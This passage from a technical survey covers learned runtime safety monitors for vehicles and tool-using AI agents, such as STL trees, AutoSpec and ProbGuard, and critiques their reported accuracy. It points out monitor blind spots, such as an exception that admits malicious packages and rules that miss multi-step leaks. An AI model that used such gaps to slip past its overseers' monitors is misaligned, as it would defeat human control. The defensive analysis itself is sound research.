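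Finding the best possible tree is NP-complete, so the program chooses one test at a time. It tunes the threshold and time window of each kind of test, keeps the test that best separates the two labels, divides the traces by its result, and repeats this on each group. The following example uses six short drives in which each car's speed is constant. The label records whether the car hit the car ahead shortly afterwards.

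| Drive | Gap at 0, 2 and 4 seconds (m) | Speed (m/s) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 10, 9 | 10 | safe |
| 2 | 14, 12, 10 | 12 | safe |
| 3 | 15, 13, 12 | 8 | safe |
| 4 | 12, 8, 4 | 2 | safe |
| 5 | 12, 8, 4 | 10 | unsafe |
| 6 | 11, 7, 3 | 12 | unsafe |

The program compares tests by measuring how mixed the labels in a group are. One measure is entropy, H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the share of unsafe drives. Entropy is 0 if all labels are the same and 1 if they are evenly split. The *information gain* of a test is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the two resulting groups, weighted by their size.

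With two unsafe drives out of six, the entropy is 0.918. The test G[0,4](d > 5) puts drives 1, 2 and 3 in one group, with entropy 0, and drives 4, 5 and 6 in the other, with entropy 0.918. Its information gain is 0.918 − (½ × 0 + ½ × 0.918) = 0.459. The best test on speed, "v > 9", puts drives 3 and 4 in one group and the other four drives in the second, for a gain of 0.252. No test on a single signal has a higher gain than 0.459, so the program tests the gap first.

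Bombara and Belta also try *misclassification gain*, the reduction in errors when every group receives its majority label. The test "v > 9" isolates two safe drives but has no misclassification gain, because two of the six drives are still misclassified. Information gain is positive for such splits, which can make later tests more effective. In a simulated harbour where the program had to find suspicious ships, trees with one test misclassified 23.5% of training traces when built with information gain and 19.4% with misclassification gain. At a depth of five tests, information gain produced fewer errors, 0.31% against 0.55%.

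For drives 4, 5 and 6, the test F[0,4](v > 5) completes the tree by separating the slow car from the two fast ones. To turn a tree into a formula, the program joins the tests along each path to an "unsafe" leaf with "and", negates the tests that failed, and joins the paths with "or". (Bombara and Belta collect the paths to "normal" leaves, which gives the negation.) Here there is one such path:

¬G[0,4](d > 5) ∧ F[0,4](v > 5)

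This formula is true if the gap is 5 metres or less at some point and the speed exceeds 5 m/s at some point, even if the two points differ. A car that drives at 10 m/s, brakes and then creeps up to a parked car would therefore cause a false alarm. The intended rule is probably F[0,4](d ≤ 5 ∧ v > 5), but each standard test examines only one signal, so the program cannot check both conditions at the same point unless a user adds a suitable test. The mistake does not show up in the six drives because no car changes speed.

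### Pruning and updating the tree

Any tree can fit its training data if it grows deep enough, so Bombara and Belta prune it. Pruning removes branches whose contribution to accuracy does not justify their size, and traces kept out of training determine how far to go. They tested this on 1,200 simulated runs of an engine's fuel control, half of them with sensor faults. A tree of depth five produced a formula with five tests, which misclassified 0.42% of training runs and 2.50% of test runs. After pruning, two tests remained:

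G[47.7,59.7](x₁ > 0.285) ∧ G[8.45,59.5](x₁ < 0.937)

Here x₁ is the reading of an oxygen sensor in the exhaust, and the formula describes normal runs. This shorter formula misclassified more training runs (2.50%) but fewer test runs (1.67%) than the longer one.

The formula's time windows are a weakness for live use. The simulated faults could begin at any moment in the 60 seconds, but the formula does not check for low readings until second 47.7. If a fault pushed the reading too low in second 10, a monitor using this formula would not raise an alarm for more than half a minute. Bombara and Belta's error rates measure only whether whole runs are labelled correctly, so they do not reflect this delay.

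In the online version, labelled traces arrive one at a time. The program passes each trace down the tree to a leaf and reconsiders that leaf if its label is wrong. It adds a test there only when the best candidate's misclassification gain exceeds the runner-up's by more than

ε = z / √(2n),

where n is the number of traces at the leaf and z depends on the chosen confidence (1.645 for 95%). With 100 traces, the lead must exceed 0.116, and with 400 it must exceed 0.058. If two tests are almost equally good, the program makes a choice once the leaf holds a set maximum number of traces.

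The online version had average error rates of 1.95% on the harbour data and 1.92% on the engine data. Stopping after 420 of the harbour traces gave a simpler formula with an error rate of 2.25%. The ε rule gives confidence that a test is the best available for a leaf, but it doesn't bound the finished monitor's errors. It assumes that new traces come from the same source as old ones. The program never replaces a test once it is in the tree, so the early tests remain even if the agent's behaviour changes.

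### Labels from a simulator, alarms from sensors

In the examples so far, the monitor could read every signal it needed, but on a real vehicle the variables that define safety are often unavailable. For example, a simulator has the exact distance between two cars, while a car on the road has only its sensor data and what its software extracts from it. Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025) learn STL monitors for this situation in *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*.

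Each simulated run produces two records, one with all the simulator's variables and one with only those available on board. A known safety formula, φ_sys, labels the run from the complete record. The learner uses the labels and the on-board records to search for a second formula, φ_obs, that predicts the label from on-board data alone. This provides thousands of labels without human reviewers, but only where someone can write φ_sys. For the office agent, the reviewers would first have to settle their dispute over "a r s".

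Sometimes an exact translation between the two sets of variables exists. In an example from Mohammadinejad and colleagues, a component delays its input by one second, so its output stays positive from second 1 to second 100 exactly when its input stays positive from second 0 to second 99. With a camera, however, very different situations can produce the same record. A strict monitor would accept a record only if every situation that could have produced it is safe. Nesterini and colleagues point out that such a monitor would reject most records, so they minimise an objective function that allows the monitor to accept some unsafe situations and reject some safe ones.

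The monitor also has to raise the alarm early enough for the car to react. Nesterini and colleagues therefore delete the last h time steps of each on-board record, where h is the *prediction horizon*, and keep the label of the whole run. With h = 100, the learner must predict the outcome from a record that stops 100 steps before the run ends.

Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, prepare the data differently. They cut each run into short overlapping windows and label each window by what happens in the next n steps, where n reflects how long the system needs to reach safety. In their example, an aircraft steers along a runway using a neural network that estimates from camera images how far the plane is from the centre line. They suggest that the monitor should use data such as the weather and the time of day, and perhaps avoid the images, which are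 the input to the network the monitor checks.

With windows, the monitor can give a verdict at any moment. The method of Nesterini and colleagues gives only one verdict per run, at a point defined by when the run ends, which isn't known while a car is still driving.

### Weighing false alarms and misses

Unsafe runs are rare, which is a problem for any learner that minimises the share of misclassified runs. If 30 of 200 training runs are unsafe, a monitor that never fires misclassifies only 15% of the runs. In *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback*, Lukina (2023) observes that most work on decision trees, including her own, optimises such conventional measures rather than formal safety.

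The cost used by Nesterini and colleagues has one part for false alarms and one for misses. Each part is

e + r/2 + (2 if e > 0.7),

where e is the error rate within that class and r is the average size of the robustness on the misclassified runs. The r/2 term penalises errors that the formula makes by a wide margin. They rescale all signals to lie between 0 and 1, so this term is at most ½. The penalty of 2 applies when a formula gets more than 70% of a class wrong.

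The table compares two monitors on the 200 training runs, leaving out the robustness terms.

| Monitor | False alarms | Misses | Runs misclassified | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires | 0 of 170 | 30 of 30 | 15% | 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Makes some errors of both kinds | 34 of 170 | 6 of 30 | 20% | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 |

The silent monitor has the lower misclassification rate but a far higher cost. Even with the largest possible robustness terms, the other monitor's cost could not exceed 1.4. Because errors are divided by class size, a miss here adds 1/30 to the cost and a false alarm adds 1/170, so a miss counts almost six times as much. Users who consider misses even more serious can choose a different cost for each kind of error.

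### Searching with a grammar and combining formulas

The user supplies a grammar, which lists the operators and comparisons that a formula may contain, and a maximum length. The program then uses simulated annealing, a random search that becomes more selective over time:

1. It picks a random formula structure from the grammar and tunes its thresholds and time limits to reduce the cost.
2. It replaces a random part of the formula with a new part and tunes the result.
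3. It keeps a cheaper formula, and it keeps one that costs Δ more with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is the "temperature".
4. It lowers T gradually and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the cost is low enough or it reaches the limit on attempts.

If the new formula scores 0.2 worse than the old one, the program accepts it 82% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 14% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. The higher acceptance rate helps the program move away from a poor starting point. The experiments allowed up to 50 attempts and used formulas with at most seven operators and comparisons, with no "until".

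Because the search is random, Nesterini and colleagues repeat it on ten separate batches of 200 runs and combine the ten resulting formulas. These formulas describe safe runs, so negative robustness is a vote for "unsafe". *Total robustness voting* adds up the ten values and predicts "unsafe" unless the sum is positive. *Largest robustness voting* uses only the value furthest from zero. If three formulas have values of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, a majority vote and total robustness voting (with a sum of 0.1) both predict "safe", but largest robustness voting predicts "unsafe".

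Each formula is short, but predicting the ensemble's verdict means reading ten of them and comparing their margins. Robustness measures distance from a threshold, which may not match how often a formula is right, so whether it is a good weight for a vote needs to be tested.

### Two driving studies

Both studies by Nesterini and colleagues use a simulated car that steers with the help of a camera. In *Lead-Follower*, it follows a black car past objects that can mislead its vision software, and a run is safe if the cars always stay 5 to 15 metres apart. In *Traffic Cones*, the car must change lanes to avoid the cones around a broken-down vehicle, and a run is safe if it always stays more than 0.75 metres from them. Each study had 2,000 training runs and 400 test runs. About 15% of runs were unsafe in Lead-Follower and 5% in Traffic Cones.

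Nesterini and colleagues compared their two voting methods with a majority vote of decision trees from Torfah's group, with Bombara and Belta's trees of STL tests, and with a method that enumerates STL formulas. They used a horizon of 100 steps and averaged the figures over ten repetitions.

| Study | Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-Follower | Total robustness | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
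| | Largest robustness | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| | Majority of decision trees | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Tree of STL tests | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Enumeration | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Traffic Cones | Total robustness | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| | Largest robustness | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| | Majority of decision trees | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| | Tree of STL tests | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Enumeration | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

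In Lead-Follower, total robustness voting caught 53 of the 69 unsafe test runs on average, with about three false alarms among 331 safe runs. The decision trees and the tree of STL tests caught none. Bombara and Belta's method returned the formula "true", which every run satisfies. It had worked well on the harbour and engine data, but half of those traces were abnormal. Accuracy does not reveal this failure, and in Traffic Cones the useless monitors have the highest accuracy.

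On Traffic Cones, a monitor that calls every run safe has an average accuracy of 0.94, so about 24 of the 400 test runs were unsafe. Total robustness voting missed about one of them, but its average accuracy of 0.93 implies about 28 errors, so it raised about 27 false alarms per repetition on average. If these had been spread evenly across the ten repetitions, average precision would have been below 0.5 instead of 0.81. The false alarms must therefore have been concentrated in a few repetitions. Anyone who trains one such ensemble should check it on separate runs before relying on it.

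Nesterini and colleagues also applied a simple majority vote to the same ten formulas. Both robustness votes beat it in Lead-Follower. In Traffic Cones, total robustness voting did best, while the results of largest robustness voting varied widely. They then changed the training data for total robustness voting and measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

- *Imbalance.* The score stayed stable when they reduced the unsafe share to 5% in Lead-Follower and 2.5% in Traffic Cones.
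- *Data size.* They cut each batch from 200 runs to as few as 50. More data helped in Lead-Follower but not in Traffic Cones.
- *Horizon.* The score remained high at 150 steps. At 50 steps it was perfect in Traffic Cones, but Nesterini and colleagues suspect that this may be too late to avoid a crash.

The result seems very encouraging because a batch of 50 Traffic Cones runs contains only two or three unsafe ones at the usual 5% unsafe share. Nesterini and colleagues attribute it to how little the simulated scenarios vary, and the runs of an agent with many kinds of task would probably vary more. Both studies also assume noise-free sensors, and the test runs come from the same simulator settings as the training runs.

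For Lead-Follower, training an ensemble took 16 hours, compared with under an hour for the decision trees. For Traffic Cones, it took 1.3 hours, compared with about eight minutes. Training happens only once, before the monitor goes into use.

### What the driving formulas check

One of the Lead-Follower formulas is

F[321,∞) G(black pixels < 37.6).

Nesterini and colleagues interpret this formula to mean that the car should not get too close to a black object. A Traffic Cones formula seemed harder to interpret, partly because it tested whether an image had fewer than zero orange pixels. They simplified it by hand to GF(s ≥ 373.9), where s is the size of the second-largest box that the vision software draws around a detected object. In unsafe runs, the software has probably not recognised all the cones in time, so this box is too small or missing.

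Both formulas can be simplified. On a finite record, "eventually always p" and "always eventually p" are each true exactly when p holds at the last step. The Lead-Follower formula therefore checks whether the last image has fewer than 38 black pixels, provided the record is longer than 321 steps. In the training data, that last step is always 100 steps before the end of the run.

In live use, the monitor would have to evaluate the formula at every step, and the verdict could switch back and forth. The reported precision counts only one verdict per run and leaves out alarms that the monitor would have raised earlier in a safe run, so the false alarm rate on the road could be considerably higher. The test was stricter for the baseline methods, since a single alarm in any window counted as a prediction of "unsafe", but this had little effect on the comparison because they rarely raised alarms.

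### Earlier tree monitors

Nesterini and colleagues write that earlier tree monitors from Torfah's group had hundreds of nodes. In their own tests, such trees had 100 to 200 nodes for Lead-Follower and 30 to 120 for Traffic Cones. Torfah's group had also proved that the error rate of a majority vote falls exponentially as monitors are added. In Lead-Follower, however, the vote labelled every run safe. A vote can correct errors that a few trees make, but not an error that most of them share.

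Cutting the runs into windows may have made the imbalance worse. An average Lead-Follower run has 1,748 steps, which gives 1,734 overlapping windows of 15 steps. If the car violates the safety rule only near the end, nearly all the windows from an unsafe run are safe. A learner could give the unsafe windows more weight, so the result doesn't show that trees are unsuitable for such data.

A large tree can still give a short explanation of a single alarm. A balanced tree with 127 nodes has only six tests on each path. Di Franco and Bezzo (2020), in *Interpretable Run-Time Monitoring and Replanning for Safe Autonomous Systems Operations*, use this in a monitor for autonomous vehicles. The monitor reports the rule behind each prediction, along with counterfactual rules, which list variables that would reverse the prediction if they changed. The planner uses these rules to choose a correction.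 In simulations and real flights, Di Franco and Bezzo tested the method on a quadrotor drone in cluttered spaces with disturbances that were absent from the training data.

A tree can also fail by raising too many alarms. In the bachelor's thesis *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, Cluitmans (2025) applied a variant of the Torfah group's method to a simulated car that had to avoid a parked one. An alarm made the car brake, and Cluitmans counted the runs that still ended in a collision, so an alarm that came too late did not count as a success. The trees kept collisions very rare with a stable alarm rate in simple scenarios, but in more complex ones they overfitted and raised far too many alarms.

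### Runs that look the same to the monitor

If the log did not record speeds, any monitor would either raise a false alarm on drive 4 or miss drive 5, because the two drives have identical gaps. The office agent has the same problem when its log does not mark secrets.

This limit applies to every learner, whatever kind of monitor it produces. If o stands for a possible record, the share of runs that a monitor gets wrong is at least

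Σₒ min(P(o, safe), P(o, unsafe)).

Suppose a record occurs in 100 runs, 10 of which turn out unsafe. A monitor that fires on it raises 90 false alarms, and one that does not fire misses 10 unsafe runs. More data would improve the estimate of the 10% but would not separate the safe runs from the unsafe ones. Torfah and colleagues note that their training tables can contain identical records with opposite labels, and they propose a step that resolves these contradictions before training. That step makes the data consistent, but it cannot restore the information needed to tell the runs apart.

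A longer horizon tends to make the problem worse because it removes the part of the record where safe and unsafe runs differ. Nesterini and colleagues show a Lead-Follower run in which the car is still following the lead car correctly 150 steps before the end, but veers towards a box at 100 steps. Their monitors also did well at 150 steps, so they may rely partly on the scene, such as a dark object in view, rather than on the car's movement. That would work only as long as such scenes usually lead to unsafe behaviour.

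A monitor can also report a risk instead of a yes/no verdict. In *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021) use a probabilistic model of the system to estimate how dangerous its hidden state is, given the observations so far. They show that directly tracking all the possible states can require exponentially growing memory, and present a more practical algorithm that computes the risk by model checking. Their method requires a model, and *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) addresses how to learn one.

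With a perfect model, the monitor could report a 10% risk for the record in the example, and the operator could decide whether that risk justifies stopping the car. The monitor would need another signal, such as speed, to tell the 10 unsafe runs from the 90 safe ones.

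## Rules and state models learned from tool-using agents

The learners described so far take a few kinds of event or a few measured signals as input. The log of a tool-using agent, by contrast, is mostly text: the user's request, the model's messages, the tool calls with their arguments, and the tools' output. Before learning can begin, someone has to decide which features of this text the monitor can refer to.

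### Turning a log into events and predicates

The simplest option is to reduce each message to a single label. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) uses a fixed function to assign every message an *activity*. If the message calls a tool, the activity is the tool's name. Otherwise the function looks for an action tag or a command in a code block, and if it finds neither, it records the message's sender and content type. On twelve public datasets of agent runs, this produced 6 to 42 different activities per dataset.

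Defining activities requires little knowledge of what could go wrong, but activities can leave out the arguments of a tool call, so deleting a temporary file and deleting a user's SSH keys may both appear as "bash".

A predicate library keeps such details. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) records each event's time, its type (before an action, after an action or a change of state), a snapshot of the state, the action and the tool's output. Each predicate is a small program that checks one event. In the code-execution library, one predicate tests for destructive operations and another for access to system files. The household-robot library has predicates for "near a danger zone" and "carrying liquid". Each library has 16 to 24 predicates. With predicates for "destructive operation" and "temporary file", a rule can treat the two deletions differently.

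Predicates can also describe the agent's current situation. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) represents each moment of a run as a state, which is a list of truth values such as "stove on, agent not in the kitchen, less than ten minutes elapsed". With n predicates there are at most 2ⁿ states, and domain experts exclude the impossible ones.

In all three systems, people choose the predicates or write the extraction function before learning starts, and the learner can't add to them. Ma and colleagues built on the predicate library of AgentSpec, the language for hand-written rules. They suggest that if the learned rules still misclassify some labelled traces, those traces show where a new predicate would help. This helps with maintenance, but only for hazards that appear in the labelled traces.

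### How AutoSpec revises a set of rules

AutoSpec starts from rules that an expert has already written and edits them to fit labelled traces. These are AgentSpec rules, and AutoSpec edits only their predicates, leaving the triggers fixed. A rule fires on an event if all its predicates are true of that event, and AutoSpec classifies a trace as unsafe if any rule fires on any of its events. The program repeats four steps:

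1. It runs the current rules on all the training traces and collects the false alarms and the misses.
2. It searches for predicates that separate the misses from the false alarms, using inductive logic programming (ILP). This is a form of machine learning that looks for the simplest logical rule that is true of every positive example and no negative one. Here the missed unsafe traces are positive and the false alarms are negative.
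3. It turns the predicates into edits. An edit can add a condition to a rule, add an exception, remove a condition, or add a whole new rule. Some candidates combine several edits, because a change that catches a missed trace may also cause new false alarms.
4. It scores every candidate on the training traces and keeps the one with the best F1 score, breaking ties by precision, then by the number of remaining errors, then by the number of rules.

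The loop ends when no candidate improves the score, when the score reaches a target, or after a set number of rounds. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with ten unsafe and 15 safe scripts. The initial rule fires on any network call, and nine of its false alarms come from package managers, which download software. ILP picks out the predicate "package manager", and AutoSpec adds it as an exception, which raises precision to 0.75. One unsafe script is still missing because it reaches the network through a subprocess that the "network call" predicate doesn't recognise. In the second round, AutoSpec adds a branch for scripts that read credentials and contact an external host. The rule is now:

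(network call ∧ ¬package manager) ∨ (reads credentials ∧ external host)

The exception in this rule deserves close review. It removes nine false alarms, but it also lets through a malicious package delivered by a package manager, unless that package triggers the second branch. None of the 25 scripts penalises this, so the exception can only raise the score.

The second branch has a different problem. In describing how ILP finds it, Ma and colleagues say that its two predicates are true at different steps of the missed trace. But they define a rule as firing only if all its predicates are true of the same event. The branch would then miss the trace it was supposed to catch, unless one of the predicates can depend on earlier events.

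This matters because many risks come from sequences of actions. Ma and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads credentials and then calls an external service, where each step is harmless alone. The office agent's intended rule, which forbids sending data after an unapproved read, has the same form. AutoSpec could learn that rule only if someone had already written a predicate for "an unapproved read is pending", and writing that predicate would be most of the work of writing the rule. Ma and colleagues leave temporal operators, such as those of LTL, to future work.

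### AutoSpec's accuracy

Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 191 code-execution traces and 100 household-robot traces, all labelled by hand. The 91 unsafe code traces come from RedCode-Exec, a benchmark with 25 categories of risky code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex generated the 100 safe ones. The code traces are very short, averaging 1.4 events. The household traces come from the benchmark SafeAgentBench and average 5.1 events, and 52 of them are unsafe.

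The four baselines were the expert's original AgentSpec rules, a language model that classified each trace after seeing five labelled examples of each kind, AutoSpec without ILP, and a method that tried random edits.

| Domain | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Expert rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 0.698 | 31 | 1 |
| | Language model | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.813 | 0 | 12 |
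| | AutoSpec without ILP | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.480 | 0 | 26 |
| | Random edits | 0.536 | 0.974 | 0.692 | 32 | 1 |
| | AutoSpec | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 2 | 0 |
| Household | Expert rules | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 | 0 | 35 |
| | Language model | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.881 | 9 | 4 |
| | AutoSpec without ILP | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0 | 26 |
| | Random edits | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 | 0 | 35 |
| | AutoSpec | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.933 | 4 | 3 |

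The expert rules raise too many false alarms for code and miss two thirds of the unsafe traces for the robot. AutoSpec corrects both problems, and its search takes 20 seconds for code and 12 for the robot. Much of its performance seems to depend on ILP. On the code traces used for training, removing ILP cut F1 from 0.98 to 0.20, and allowing only one edit at a time cut F1 to 0.72.

Ma and colleagues write that these scores come from a test set separate from the traces used to choose AutoSpec's rules, but the reported numbers don't fit this description. In the household domain, a recall of 0.327 with 35 misses implies 52 unsafe test traces. That is every unsafe trace in the dataset, so none would have been left for training.

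In the code domain, the baselines' figures imply 38 unsafe test traces, while AutoSpec's imply 48, so the methods were apparently tested on different data. AutoSpec's reported training scores, 0.980 and 0.933, match its test scores to three decimal places. The most likely explanation is that AutoSpec's headline figures are training scores.

In a clearer test, Ma and colleagues had AutoSpec learn from a random 70% of the traces and scored it on the other 30%.

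| Domain | F1 on training traces | F1 on held-out traces | Held-out precision | Held-out recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.973 | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.917 |
| Household | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.889 |

These are the figures to use. They are still good, but the household result is less impressive than it looks at 0.933. Only about 30 household traces were held out, and the ratios are consistent with catching 16 of 18 unsafe traces and raising false alarms on four of 12 safe ones, which would be a false alarm rate of one third. The split was random, so the training and held-out sets contain traces from the same risk categories. The results therefore don't show how well the rules work with a new tool or a new kind of hazard, although Ma and colleagues describe this as a test of incoming tasks.

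The way the safe traces were generated also weakens the code result. Ma and colleagues prompted GPT-5.1-Codex to write safe operations that resemble the unsafe categories but don't trigger the security predicates. AutoSpec then had to separate safe from unsafe traces using predicates from the same kind of library. This would have been trivial if the prompts had worked perfectly, but the expert rules still raised 31 false alarms on safe traces, and the resemblance to unsafe categories makes the task harder. When AutoSpec started from a rule that never fired, F1 still rose from zero to 0.815 in a single round, which suggests that a few predicates were enough to separate most of the traces.

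The two groups also come from different sources, so a predicate could distinguish them by coding style. A much better test would use safe traces from ordinary users, whose scripts delete files and call external services for good reasons.

The high share of unsafe traces also makes AutoSpec's results look better than they would if unsafe runs were rare. On the higher household figures, AutoSpec raised false alarms on 4 of 48 safe traces and missed 3 of 52 unsafe ones. If only one run in a hundred were unsafe, about one in ten alarms from a monitor with these error rates would be correct. Practitioners in a small study found the learned rules easy to understand.

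### State machines built from observed runs

AutoSpec needs labels to learn its rules. Cho and colleagues first build a model of what the agent usually does, without labels, and use labels only afterwards to find which behaviour is associated with failure. In automata learning theory, the first step is called learning from "positive examples", meaning sequences that actually occurred. These include both successful and failed runs, so "positive" does not mean safe here.

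The model is a *directly-follows* state machine. It has one state for each activity plus a start state, and an arrow from one activity to another if the second ever came directly after the first. The program first stores all the runs in a tree, where runs share a branch until they differ. It then merges all nodes with the same last activity. Finally, it drops any arrow that occurred only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

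The five labelled episodes of the office agent ("r a s", "s r", "r", "r s" and "r r s") give these counts:

| Last activity | Next activity (count) |
|---|---|
| start | r (4), s (1) |
| r | s (2), r (1), a (1) |
| a | s (1) |
| s | r (1) |

The filter removes the arrows from start to s, from r to r and from r to a. The remaining machine can replay "r s", the leak. It cannot replay "r a s" past the r, because the agent asked for approval only once. A monitor that treated unfamiliar behaviour as unsafe would stop the careful run and allow the leak.

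Five episodes are far too few for such a filter, and on thousands of runs it removes only rare behaviour. More data doesn't solve the underlying problem, because a model of usual behaviour includes the agent's usual mistakes. Cho and colleagues measured how much of each run their machines could replay, and found that this predicted failure no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so a perfect score has an AUROC of 1.

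The machine's state also depends only on the last activity. It is in the same state after "r z" and "r a z", so the state doesn't show whether a following s would be an approved send or a leak. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that, for predicting the next activity, the state machine is equivalent to a table of which activity follows which.

The state machines are small and quick to build. Across the twelve datasets, they had 7 to 43 states, took at most 110 milliseconds to construct, and could replay at least 99.7% of the activities in new runs. They also rejected all random sequences and at least 99.9% of shuffled ones in the datasets tested, so they do not simply accept any sequence.

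The learned state machines also seem to depend more on the agent's tools and tasks than on the language model. In three customer-service test suites, machines built from one model's runs could replay 96% to 99% of the activities in other models' runs. Failure prediction carried over less well, with AUROC averaging 0.877 when training and test runs came from the same model and 0.786 when they came from different models. An operator who switches models should therefore test the predictor again.

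### Predicting failure and stopping early

Cho and colleagues replay each run through the machine and record features for each state, such as how often the agent visits it, how long its messages are and how many errors occur there. They also measure how surprising the run's transitions are. They then train a gradient-boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees, to predict failure from these features.

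On held-out runs, AUROC was 0.941 for telecom customer service, 0.903 for web navigation, 0.799 for the coding agent SWE-agent and 0.703 for a synthetic coding dataset. The result most relevant to safety is 0.894 on ATBench, a set of 1,000 runs labelled safe or unsafe. All the other labelled datasets record whether the agent completed its task, so an agent that leaks a secret while finishing its work would count as a success.

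The monitor scored well on ATBench (0.894), but people can read only its 15-state machine, not the classifier on top of it. In a separate comparison that used a simpler logistic regression, the standard machine reached only 0.553. Using the labels to regroup the activities raised this to 0.696. Much of the 0.894 therefore probably comes from the additional features or the stronger classifier.

Some of the patterns are easy to understand. Failed SWE-agent runs returned to earlier states about 55 times on average, compared with 25 times for successful runs, and often got stuck in a loop of edits. In web navigation, however, successful runs looped more than failed ones (9.9 times against 6.4), perhaps because browsing back and forth is a normal way to find things. A rule that treats looping as a bad sign therefore applies to coding agents and would have to be checked again for each new kind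 of agent.

Cho and colleagues also built a readable monitor that could stop SWE-agent early. Its two conditions test the run's *cycle rate* (a measure of repetition) and the number of different states the run has visited. The monitor fired on average after 32% of the run. With failed runs as the positive class, it had a precision of 85.9%, a recall of 95.5% and an F1 of 0.904.

These figures are high largely because 84.3% of the runs failed. Out of 1,000 runs, 843 would fail and 157 would succeed. A recall of 95.5% means 805 correct alarms, and a precision of 85.9% means about 132 false ones, so the monitor would stop about 84% of the successful runs. Cho and colleagues point out that flagging every run gives an F1 of 0.914, slightly higher than the monitor's. They prefer to judge their features by AUROC, which was 0.66 after a quarter of the run, better than chance but too weak to justify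 stopping an agent automatically.

A stricter rule on the cycle rate alone has a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 45.1%. With the same share of failures, it would stop about 11% of successful runs, although Cho and colleagues describe its false alarm rate as near zero. Its precision is high despite these false alarms because failures are so common.

### From a state machine to a probability

ProbGuard models the agent's behaviour as a *Markov chain*, a state machine in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. Experts choose the predicates that define the states. Wang and Wei estimate the probabilities by counting transitions in recorded runs. The runs need no labels because an expert defines which states are unsafe. While the agent works, the monitor looks up the probability that the run will stay safe from the current state, and fires if it falls below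 a threshold θ.

Suppose a chain for the office agent has three states: an unapproved read is pending (P), the run has ended safely (D), and data has leaked (U). The agent never leaves D or U. Out of ten recorded steps from P, the agent stayed in P six times, moved to D three times and moved to U once. If x is the probability of eventually reaching U from P, then

x = 0.1 + 0.6x, so x = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

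In the next step, the agent can leak with probability 0.1, or stay in P with probability 0.6 and face the same risk again. The probability of staying safe is 0.75, so a monitor with θ = 0.7 does not fire.

Wang and Wei usually adjust the counts to avoid treating a transition as impossible just because it hasn't happened yet. They add 1 to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible. The counts become 7, 4 and 2 out of 13, and

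x = (2/13)/(1 − 7/13) = 1/3.

The probability of staying safe is now 0.67, and the same monitor fires. If the ten steps had included seven stays, three safe endings and no leak, the adjusted risk would still be 20%. This caution is sensible, but with so little data the alarm depends as much on the adjustment as on the agent's behaviour. With 100 steps in the original proportions, the adjusted risk would be 26%, close to the unadjusted 25%.

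Without the state D, the agent would either stay in P or leak, so the probability of an eventual leak would be 1 even if leaks were rare. A monitor for long-running agents therefore needs a state for finished runs or a limit on how far ahead it predicts.

For rules with a deadline, such as "stop within ten seconds of a yellow light", Wang and Wei run a countdown alongside the chain. If the countdown expires before the car stops, the combined system enters an unsafe state. The calculation is then the same as before.

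### ProbGuard's results

Wang and Wei first tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. They learned each chain from 30 simulated runs and measured how many seconds before a violation the monitor fired.

| Violation | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Red light, scenario 2 | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Collision, scenario 3 | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
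| Red light, scenario 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Red light, scenario 5 | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Collision, scenario 6 | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| *False alarm rate on safe runs* | 0% | 75% | 100% |

The monitor fired before every violation at all three thresholds. But the longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came from a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe run. A monitor that always fires at the start would give even longer warnings. Only the results for θ = 0.3 are useful, and they are mixed. Four of the seven warnings came more than six seconds ahead, which is plenty of time to brake. The other three came less than a second ahead, and one of them, at 0.01 seconds, was shorter than the 0.1 seconds the monitor needs to compute its result.

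The second test used a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini, again with 30 recorded runs per task. When the monitor fired, it either stopped the robot or added a warning to the prompt. The warning listed the safety rule at risk, the current state and the transition that made the predicted risk so high. The model could then change its plan.

Wang and Wei report the share of runs that became unsafe and the share that completed the task. Without a monitor, the two shares add up to 100%, so each run was apparently either unsafe or completed. If the monitor changes nothing until it stops a run, we can estimate its miss rate and false alarm rate from how these shares change when the monitor is added.

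| Response | θ | Unsafe | Completed | Estimated miss rate | Estimated false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | – | – |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 72% | 18% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 53% | 31% |
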